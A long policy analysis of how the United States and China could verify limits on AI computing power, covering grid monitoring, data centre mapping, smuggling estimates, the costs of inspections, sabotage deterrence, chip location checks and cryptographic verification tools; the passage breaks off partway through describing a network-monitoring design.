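A data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 megawatts day and night. Power companies can see this load, but it could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. One estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and most do not specialise in AI. Electricity records are therefore most useful for checking a building that already looks suspicious in satellite images.

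In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asks how much more a government could learn from its own country's grid. He looks for clusters as small as 16 H100s, the size at which registration would begin under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, so it would stand out immediately on a residential meter. It would also stand out on most business meters because it draws power steadily day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six used power that steadily.

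Power companies already find loads of this size. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The power company BC Hydro compared the electricity flowing through its local lines with the amounts recorded by customers' meters, traced the losses and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

For clusters that would not stand out in the data, Parshall calculates how many random visits inspectors would need. If 130 forbidden clusters are scattered among 235,000 possible sites and inspectors visit 5,300 of those sites over two years, the chance that they miss every cluster is (1 − 5,300/235,000)<sup>130</sup>, or about 5 per cent. The next table gives the results for the case least favourable to the inspectors, assuming that they recognise every cluster they visit.

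| Size of the forbidden training run, in operations | Visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | About 40,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | About 6,700 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | About 800 |

Inspectors need fewer visits to detect a larger training run because it uses more clusters, and finding any one of them exposes the violation. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 visits a year, so inspecting on this scale would be expensive but not absurd.

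The results are less encouraging for a quota on the number of chips a state holds. Finding one illegal cluster is enough to show that a forbidden training run may be under way, but not to establish how many chips the state has in total. If inspectors visited a random 2 per cent of the possible sites and found three clusters, the best estimate would be 150 clusters nationwide, but any number from about 30 to 440 would be consistent with the result.

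Parshall also assumes that the inspectors can trust the meter data. That is reasonable when an American agency is looking for an American company breaking the rules. But Washington has no comparable access to Chinese meters, and if Beijing supplied the data, Washington would have to decide whether to believe it. Grid monitoring could therefore help each government enforce a quota on its own companies, but without inspections or a way to authenticate the data, it would do little to reassure the other government.

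### Human sources

A data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers, hardware suppliers and people to run it, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. It treats satellite images as only a supplement. States could also use human sources at once, whereas many of the technical methods still need years of development.

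Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the other state's consent, but formal interviews require it. A foreign body can offer whistleblowers protection and rewards without that consent, but the host state can punish anyone who accepts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that whistleblowers will be especially valuable to international verifiers, who could not otherwise obtain the whistleblowers' information.

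Human sources can reveal a facility of any size, but small sites employ fewer people. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster needs hands-on work by a technician about once a year. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need more than 600 interventions a year, though a few technicians could do them all. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden data centre and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one reveals it is 87 per cent. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities for data centres, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of all three human methods unclear.

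Other intelligence methods would probably add less. The heaviest data traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, where outsiders cannot easily intercept it. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site but are impractical for searching a whole country.

### What Epoch AI can map in each country

Epoch AI's map of AI data centres is the best public test of how much these methods find in practice. According to its *Methodology*, researchers first look for sites in company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images. They distinguish data centres from warehouses by the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Then they estimate the cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, convert it into electrical power and work out how many chips that power could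 run.

The last step depends on guessing the right chip. A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment could run about 57,000 chips if each used 1 kilowatt, or 1.74 kilowatts including its share of the servers and network. That is about 144,000 H100-equivalents if each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, but only 57,000 if they are older chips worth one H100 each. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time.

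Power estimates are fairly good. For one Google building in Nebraska, an estimate based on seven cooling towers with two fans each came to 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be much larger if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside but can still house tens of thousands of chips.

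On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the map's 96 sites are American, including the five with the most compute. Those five hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice the median estimate for all of China at the end of 2025. When the map had 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

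Epoch AI's map under-represents China, which has three of the 86 sites, or about 3.5 per cent, but about 10 per cent of the world's compute. This gap is only a rough measure of Chinese secrecy, because Epoch AI began with American sites and generally gives priority to the largest, although it includes smaller ones abroad. With more effort, it might find many more sites in China.

Outsiders have been able to track construction and operations at Horinger, a Chinese site. Epoch AI dated the start of land clearing to October 2023 and concluded that the first building was running by June 2025 because satellite images showed its fans turning. Similar signs showed that a second building was operating in May 2026 and a third in August. A local government announcement later reported that another building had passed a completion check in September. Public records can also reveal individual chip purchases.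 C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, used government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

### Is the United States already more visible?

American public records are nevertheless much richer. A data centre with diesel backup generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may give the number and power of the generators, the owner, the address and a plan of the buildings. Local governments often put these documents online. They also reveal plans before construction starts, when satellites have nothing to photograph. Tax agreements, grid operators' forecasts and companies' statements to investors provide more information, and journalists follow up local complaints. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New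 York Times.

Anyone in Beijing can read these records, so China can learn about large American data centres with almost no effort, while the United States has to rely more on satellites, trade data and spies to learn about Chinese ones. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difference between open and closed states in the case of weapons.

The records have gaps, however. A permit gives the planned power supply, not the number of chips the company eventually installs. The generators may support only part of the site, especially at the largest data centres. Epoch AI often cannot find out which AI company is using a building or how much of it that company rents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a great deal of compute. Government sites for military or intelligence work may also leave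 fewer public records than commercial ones, and Beijing would worry about those sites most.

Although the United States is more open, estimates of its total compute may be no more certain in absolute terms than estimates of China's. With an American lead of 7 to 1, a 5 per cent error in the American figure would be as large as a 35 per cent error in the Chinese one.

### Why the Chinese total is so uncertain

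Chip accounting works best when a few foreign companies make the chips and sell them openly. Many of the chips available to Chinese developers are not made and sold that way. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates each source of Chinese compute separately.

| Source of compute | Middle estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
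|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Estimates of China's legal AI chip purchases fall in a narrow range because the foreign sellers are public companies that report their sales. Chinese production is harder to estimate because Huawei accounts for about three-quarters of it, and analysts' figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. ChinaTalk could use reports from several smaller Chinese chip companies, and more information may emerge as some of them prepare to go public. It is also unclear whether Chinese chips perform as well as their specifications suggest.

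Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting this total to discount doubtful claims and include undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. Epoch AI also multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave an overall median of 660,000.

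The two results are close, but both depend on weak assumptions. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

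Trade statistics offer an independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a comparison can show that something is wrong with the trade records, but not where any smuggled chips went after they reached China.

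Satellite images don't show who is renting the chips in a data centre, so they can't measure how much compute a state's firms rent abroad. The buildings themselves are often easy to see, and Epoch AI's map places one in Johor, Malaysia, among the five largest data centres in the world by power. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. The US government could require American cloud companies to report this without China's agreement, so rented capacity may be the part of China's compute that it could measure most easily. It would find it harder to get this information from cloud companies based elsewhere.

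ChinaTalk's total looks more reliable because Nick Corvino, working separately, also estimated about 2.8 million in a companion analysis of how much computing Chinese AI models would need. But Corvino describes this method as less precise and dependent on guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

Beijing publishes national figures. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official total of 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. An exaFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and the total is equivalent to roughly 800,000 H100s. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gives the national goal for 2025 as 105 exaFLOPS. Either China exceeded its goal about sevenfold or the two figures count different things. Outsiders cannot tell which without a list of sites and chips, and a total alone gives them very little to verify.

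### How much could each side hide?

These findings support only rough estimates of undeclared compute. If China's quota were 2 million H100-equivalents and America's were 14 million, the nominal ratio would be 7 to 1.

| Estimate | China | Share of its quota | United States | Share of its quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,000 | 5% | 100,000 | Under 1% |
| Middle | 400,000 | 20% | 700,000 | 5% |
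| High | 1.3 million | 65% | 2.4 million | 17% |

The low figure for both countries is a single hidden site of the largest size that *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out. China's middle figure is Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute minus the 280,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged cases. Its high figure is the top of Epoch AI's range minus roughly the same amount. The American middle figure assumes that 72 per cent of the million or so untraceable chips are in the United States, in line with its share of the world's compute. The American high figure is 72 per cent of all 3.36 million chips outside China that Epoch AI had not traced to an owner.

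These figures measure what the public cannot account for and are not statistical confidence intervals. Each government surely knows more about the other than the public does. American investigators may have traced smuggled chips that no indictment mentions, and some chips in the public cases may never have reached China. China's middle figure could rise by about 200,000 H100-equivalents if analysts have underestimated Chinese production, and by several hundred thousand more if the agreement counted rented compute toward the user's total. The American figures are especially weak because researchers have looked much harder for hidden compute in China than in the United States.

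Compute on the scale of the high figures would also be difficult to keep secret for long. To keep each site below the size that satellites can usually detect, a state would have to spread 1.3 million H100-equivalents across at least 130 sites, or 2.4 million across at least 240. Each site would have suppliers, staff and electricity bills, so a rival would probably find some of the sites within a few years.

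In the earlier model of the bargaining range, China's 400,000 would be a bigger obstacle than America's 700,000 if the leader insisted on any ratio above 1.75 to 1. Whether the Chinese figure grew or shrank after the agreement would depend largely on domestic production. Smuggled chips wear out and become obsolete, and Washington can try to stop new ones at the source. But Taiwanese customs records don't cover chips made in Chinese factories, so the more of its own chips China makes, the less Washington will learn from foreign chip accounting.

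## Who would lose more from compute inspections, the United States or China?

China would probably lose more from inspections that only count chips, because outsiders know less about how many it has, where they are and who supplied them. The United States would probably lose more if inspectors also had access to software, because its companies have the more advanced models and training methods. Verifying a cap on chips held requires counting them but no access to software, so American companies could keep their most valuable secrets while China gave up many of its own.

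No government has inspected a rival's AI data centres, so any comparison depends on judging what secrets each side has and how the other could use them.

### What inspectors could reveal

| Information | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Who probably loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Small, because company accounts and permits already reveal much | Ends uncertainty about its capacity | China |
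| Location | Small for commercial sites, larger for military ones | Exposes sites that satellites and public records miss | China |
| Quality and origin of chips | Small, because American companies buy openly | Exposes smugglers and the true performance of Chinese chips | China |
| Bottlenecks | Shows where Chinese export restrictions would hurt | Shows where American export controls would hurt | Probably China |
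| Military use | Shows which sites serve the armed forces and spy agencies | The same, and may lead to sanctions on buyers | Unclear |
| Training methods | Gives away techniques behind the American lead | Smaller, because its companies are mostly behind | United States |
| Model weights | Hands over a finished model | Small where companies already publish them | United States |

China would lose more in most categories, but the categories are not equally important. A single stolen model could be worth more to a rival than the addresses of a hundred data centres, because anyone with enough chips and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it.

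Each side would benefit from knowing the other's bottlenecks. If inspectors found Huawei processors unused for lack of foreign memory chips, Washington would know that tighter controls on memory would hurt China most. Beijing could use a list of American shortages in the same way, since it dominates the supply of rare earths. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, report that the Trump administration shelved a ban on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres early in 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths.

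### What a count could cost China

An exact count could help China if it has more compute than Washington believes, and hurt it if it has less. Suppose Washington thinks China has about 2 million H100-equivalents and offers a quota of that size. If inspectors find only 1 million, Washington may halve its offer. If they find 3 million, Beijing can argue for a quota 50% larger.

Chinese companies have sometimes chosen to show their strength, as Huawei did in September 2025 when it published a three-year plan for its AI chips, including their expected performance. But showing unexpected strength can also provoke the leader. If Washington learned that China had 3 million H100-equivalents, it might offer a larger quota, or it might decide that its export controls were failing and tighten them. A weak follower therefore has a clearer reason to refuse a count than a strong one, which has to guess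 how its rival would react.

The origin of the chips is a more definite problem for Beijing. Nvidia could use a serial number to identify the first buyer, and investigators could then follow the chip from one dealer to the next. They could learn less from the brand alone than they once could, because Washington has decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) think those sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to have weakened China's drive to make its own chips.

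Journalists have had to piece together these supply routes slowly. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation that used thousands of shipping records to trace exports by Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Washington had put Inspur on its trade blacklist but not Aivres, which exported more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's most advanced chips to Southeast Asia. The computers ended up serving Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. C4ADS traced another importer, Megaspeed of Singapore, which bought $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and may have owners with ties to China. A list of serial numbers from inside Chinese data centres would make such investigations much quicker.

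China would mainly lose its future supply of smuggled chips, since those already in the country would keep working. If smuggled chips stay useful for about five years, China needs roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents a year to maintain the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimated. A quota would not remove this need, because China would still have to replace old chips to stay at its ceiling. The loss will shrink as Chinese factories produce more chips, so keeping the smuggled chips' origin secret matters most now.

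### Would inspections make sabotage easier?

Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted banking and payments, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). An article on Georgia Tech's website calls this the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, though it is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain.

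*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that rivals might attack each other's AI projects in peacetime. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, could let one state dominate the others, so rivals would sabotage a project that seemed close to producing it. They could start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. A government that expects this will hesitate to bid for dominance.

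Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists concealment, reassurance, stronger defences and threats of retaliation among the ways a state could deter attacks on its AI industry. If he is right about concealment, a state that admits inspectors is helping a potential saboteur. China would lose more of this protection than the United States, because the addresses of most large American data centres are already public.

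A saboteur needs more than addresses, however. An attacker with missiles can find a large data centre without an inspector's help, but one that wants to stay hidden would gain more from someone inside the building, who could see how the power and cooling systems work or tamper with the equipment. Inspections would create this danger in both countries, and the most tempting target might well be American.

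In the worked example in *Superintelligence Strategy*, China sabotages an American project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, restates the argument with China again as the saboteur. China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, so it would act to prevent this, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If so, the United States, as the leader, has more reason to protect its sites. But Mueller suggests that a state that already had the most advanced AI might attack a rival to preserve its lead, which would make China the target. Mueller also suggests that China might prefer to let the United States develop superintelligence first, then steal the results and put them to better use. China would then want to spy on American data centres but not damage them.

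Critics doubt that governments could run such a system safely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor evidence of how close a rival is to superintelligence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than American competitors' models. The United States might also attack by mistake if it saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. The article adds that China could spread false information to make its progress look slower and so reduce the risk of sabotage.

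Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. RAND researchers have raised the simpler objection that a government loses its project whether it halts the work or a rival destroys it. If that loss is the only penalty, a determined government may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to others. They add that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposals. This answers the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but does not show that governments could tell a threatening project from a harmless one.

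Hendrycks and Khoja also want each side's projects to remain visible and vulnerable to the other, with inspections of data centres as one possible method. They think a secret, heavily protected project is more likely to cause a crisis. Inspections could prevent some mistakes. In the example of the stockpiled chips, an inspector could confirm that they were in a cloud company's data centres. But a cautious government would want to avoid the vulnerability that Hendrycks and Khoja consider stabilising, and counting the chips would not show what the company was doing with them.

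A state could reduce the risk from inspections by making its AI industry harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do this to deter conflict over AI. If a country spread its compute across many sites and kept spare capacity, revealing any one location would do it less harm. Verifiers would find dispersed compute harder to count, however, and would need more inspections.

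### What the United States could lose

Weights are much easier to steal than chips. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A Chinese company that obtained the weights of the best American model could run it without paying for the training. American spies would gain less from stealing Chinese weights because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models. But Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed, so they also have something to lose.

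Training methods could matter even more under a quota. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents and learned an American technique that doubled what each could do, it would gain the equivalent of another 2 million. That is more than the 1.3 million it might hide under the previous section's high estimate. In this case, inspections that found every hidden chip but leaked the technique would leave the United States worse off than no inspections.

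Some of what an inspector might learn is less valuable. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that advanced AI companies in both countries already understand general facts about how computing power, data and model design affect performance, so publishing them would hardly change the balance. This argument does not cover a company's unpublished techniques.

Shah and Feldman describe how physical access could lead to theft. In a shared data centre, American and Chinese companies may rent space inches apart. Technicians, many of them short-term contractors, constantly swap servers, and one of them could plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered copy. Shared sites make up more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and hold about a fifth of its computing capacity. An inspector would have less time and more supervision than a technician,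 but would have a foreign government's backing.

The danger of inspections depends partly on what China can already steal. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. If Chinese intelligence can get model weights by hacking, a few supervised visits to count chips add little to the risk. Inspections would add more risk if the companies improved their security against hackers.

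Private ownership would also make inspections harder for the United States to accept. Inspectors would enter buildings that belong to competing companies and hold the data of thousands of customers. The companies could use lawyers and lobbyists to resist, and they would have a good argument about trade secrets. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it required inspectors to have either the owner's consent or a warrant. The Chinese government could order a company to open its doors, but it could also order the company to hide something. That gives the United States a reason to want more intrusive inspections in China than it would accept at home.

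American companies would resist inspections even if China had more to lose. They could limit their losses by agreeing only to a count of their chips. China's losses would be harder to avoid, because inspectors would need to check the very facts it wants to keep secret, the number and location of its chips.

### Is hidden compute like a hidden warhead?

China's nuclear secrecy can deter an attack because an attacker that leaves even one missile intact may lose a city. A data centre that survives an attack usually cannot retaliate, but it can continue the work the attacker wanted to stop.

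Suppose the follower has 20 known data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and a rival that wants to stop a project needing 500,000 can destroy 18 of them. With only 200,000 left, the project would end. If the follower had another 400,000 in unknown places, it would have 600,000 left and could carry on. A rival that suspected this might decide an attack was pointless. But if the follower had hidden only 100,000, the attack would still stop the project. Deterring an attack this way requires a large hidden stock of compute, whereas a few hidden missiles may be enough to deter one.

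Secrecy about compute can also give a rival a reason to attack, unlike hidden missiles, which make an attack more dangerous for the attacker. Suppose the rival fears a system that needs 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If inspections proved that the follower had only 2 million, the rival could relax. If the follower might have another 400,000, the rival might think that waiting was more dangerous and that it had to act quickly. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

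Hidden compute would be more like a warhead if it held a finished model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks, because the state could then threaten to retaliate after losing its known data centres. An unexplained stock of chips would be a weak threat, so the state would need to reveal something about what the model could do to convince its rival that the model existed.

Nuclear weapons also reduce the need for secret compute. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If Fearon is right, China's nuclear missiles already deter attacks that threaten its survival, regardless of what rivals know about its chips. The missiles would do less to deter covert sabotage, because China might not know who was responsible and would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a ruined data centre.

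The analogy between chips and missiles works better for bargaining. Beijing could demand concessions in return for openness about its chips, as it does with its missiles. The analogy is poor for deterrence, because secrecy protects compute less than it protects missiles, and secrecy about compute may alarm a rival more.

### Does Beijing see compute this way?

The claim that Beijing treats compute secrecy as a deterrent is inferred from its nuclear policy, and China's conduct gives it only limited support. China publishes a national total for computing power, which it has never done for warheads. In 2022 the government also named ten regional clusters of data centres, including Horinger, as part of a plan to move computing to places with cheaper electricity. DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. These disclosures fall short of a list of sites and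 chips, but a government that considered compute as secret as its missiles would probably have revealed less.

Chinese law restricts what companies can tell foreigners. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A revised secrecy law that took effect in 2024 also protects "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. A data centre operator might refuse to answer a foreign inspector because it could not tell what the law allowed. But these are general laws, and a treaty could authorise the necessary disclosures. The laws are better evidence of official caution than of a strategy for deterring the United States.

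Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that China and the United States should build ways to check each other's AI systems without waiting for trust. Dong cites Cold War inspections and satellite monitoring, and wants independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. American companies would ask for the same protection. Dong also suspects that American institutions write safety standards that favour American companies, so China might distrust an inspection system designed by the United States even if it revealed few secrets.

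Dong's proposals concern testing AI models, and an expert who supports such tests might still oppose counting chips. Dong's colleague Sun Chenghao is more cautious. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun writes that nuclear weapons and "other key strategic capabilities" are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term. Sun does not say whether computing power is one of those capabilities. If Beijing decided that it was, the experience with nuclear weapons would become a much better guide.

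Experts from the two countries have also begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese and Western researchers examine how governments could turn broad AI commitments into claims that others can check. They think verification could widen the scope for cooperation, but say that finding methods acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. Their work shows that Chinese scholars can discuss the subject, but this falls short of official consent to inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access, verification and relative advantage could disrupt even the existing government talks on AI safety.

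### The dispute over chip location checks

China's clearest official reaction to outside monitoring of chips came in July 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and it cited claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

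Beijing had several possible motives. A chip that an American company could switch off would be a danger to any Chinese user, and a chip that reported its location could expose smugglers. The accusation also encouraged Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which suited the government's industrial policy. The episode shows that Beijing objects to monitoring that Washington imposes and controls, but it is much weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a negotiated system that also covered American chips.

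The lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, is still before Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported in July that the act might become part of the annual defence bill, and negotiations were continuing in mid-November. Supporters want it because chip smuggling is extensive. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

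The bill would let the US Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. In one signal-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in China. Such a check identifies only the chip's region, so it would be of little use for planning an attack, though a system that reported exact addresses would be more useful for that purpose.

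Americans disagree about whether the checks would work and whether they would be safe. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that it could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location checks would give hackers a new way into the chips. The Chinese regulator's complaint is similar, but the American critics are worried about the security of the United States and its allies.

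The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, replies that the bill would not create a back door. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. This may reassure American customers, but Beijing would assume that Washington could obtain data held by an American company. Shah and Feldman assume the same of Chinese companies when they warn that China's intelligence laws bind Chinese tenants in shared data centres.

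Rehman (2026), a blogger who stresses that they have no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's inspection option, in the March text, calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move the chips beforehand.

Even if these checks worked perfectly, they would not verify a compute quota. Enforcing export controls requires finding out whether a particular chip has gone to China, but verifying a quota requires knowing the total number there. A chip that stopped replying might be in China, in storage or broken. The bill also would not cover the chips that Huawei makes or the American chips that stay in the United States. China would bear nearly all the harm from disclosure and learn nothing about American compute in return.

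## Can technical verification reveal compliance without revealing secrets?

Technical verification can probably let inspectors check what declared chips compute without learning a developer's code, data or model weights, but no such system is ready for use between rival states. It is much worse at hiding how many chips there are. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. That argument is strongest for rules about what developers do with their chips. It is weaker for a compute quota, which limits a quantity that is among the things China may want to hide.

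### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that models and outputs came from the work the operator reported, and that the models, data and code comply with the rules. For undeclared work, they must confirm that known data centres are doing none and that no hidden data centres exist. Chips, network monitors and cryptography can help with all but the last task, which depends on satellites, trade records and human sources.

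Shih and colleagues, the Chinese and Western researchers mentioned earlier, describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight includes audits and interviews, cryptographic proofs replace some of the inspector's work with mathematics, and infrastructure includes monitoring equipment. Governments have the most experience with oversight. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, Chinese and European initiatives already use audits and require developers to report on their own systems, but self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

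Most of the technical tools rely on cryptographic commitments. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find a second file that produces the same string. An operator who gives an inspector the string therefore commits to the file's contents without revealing them. If the contents are easy to guess, as a chip count is, the operator adds a long random number before hashing so that the inspector cannot find them by trying every possibility.

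| Tool | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Whom the host must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that sign records | Whether a chip ran the declared program | Code, data and weights | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Network monitors | Hashes of the data entering and leaving | The data | Nobody, if it can check all the monitor's output |
| Re-running samples | Whether sampled work matches the record | Everything else, if the check happens in a sealed room | Its own computer and the room's security |
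| Power meters | How much electricity the site uses, and when | Code, data and weights | Whoever installs the meter |
| Jointly trusted data centre | The results of agreed tests | The material tested | The builders and guards from both states |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a calculation followed stated rules | The private inputs | Whoever designed the proof system |

### Chips that sign records, and monitors that replace them

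A chip can hold a secret key that only it can use. When it starts, it checks that its software is approved. As it works, it uses the key to sign receipts containing hashes of the program and data. The inspector uses the matching public key to confirm that the receipts came from that chip.

Receipts can reveal a lot, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the device turn them into a simple claim, for instance that the chip did no training, and release only that claim. If engineers cannot automate this step, an inspector could study the receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they remember. The host would then have no way to check what the inspector remembered, which is the problem Vaynman identified with human inspectors.

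Some leading chips already have security features of this kind, but a rival has little reason to trust them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, points out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing has alleged that Nvidia's H20 contained back doors, and Washington would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips. New features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

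Network monitors avoid this problem because they can work with chips that neither side trusts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of one such design, follows a single request to an AI model through the system:

1. The request and the answer travel along an optical fibre. The inspector's device copies the traffic, hashes it and sends only the hashes out of the building.
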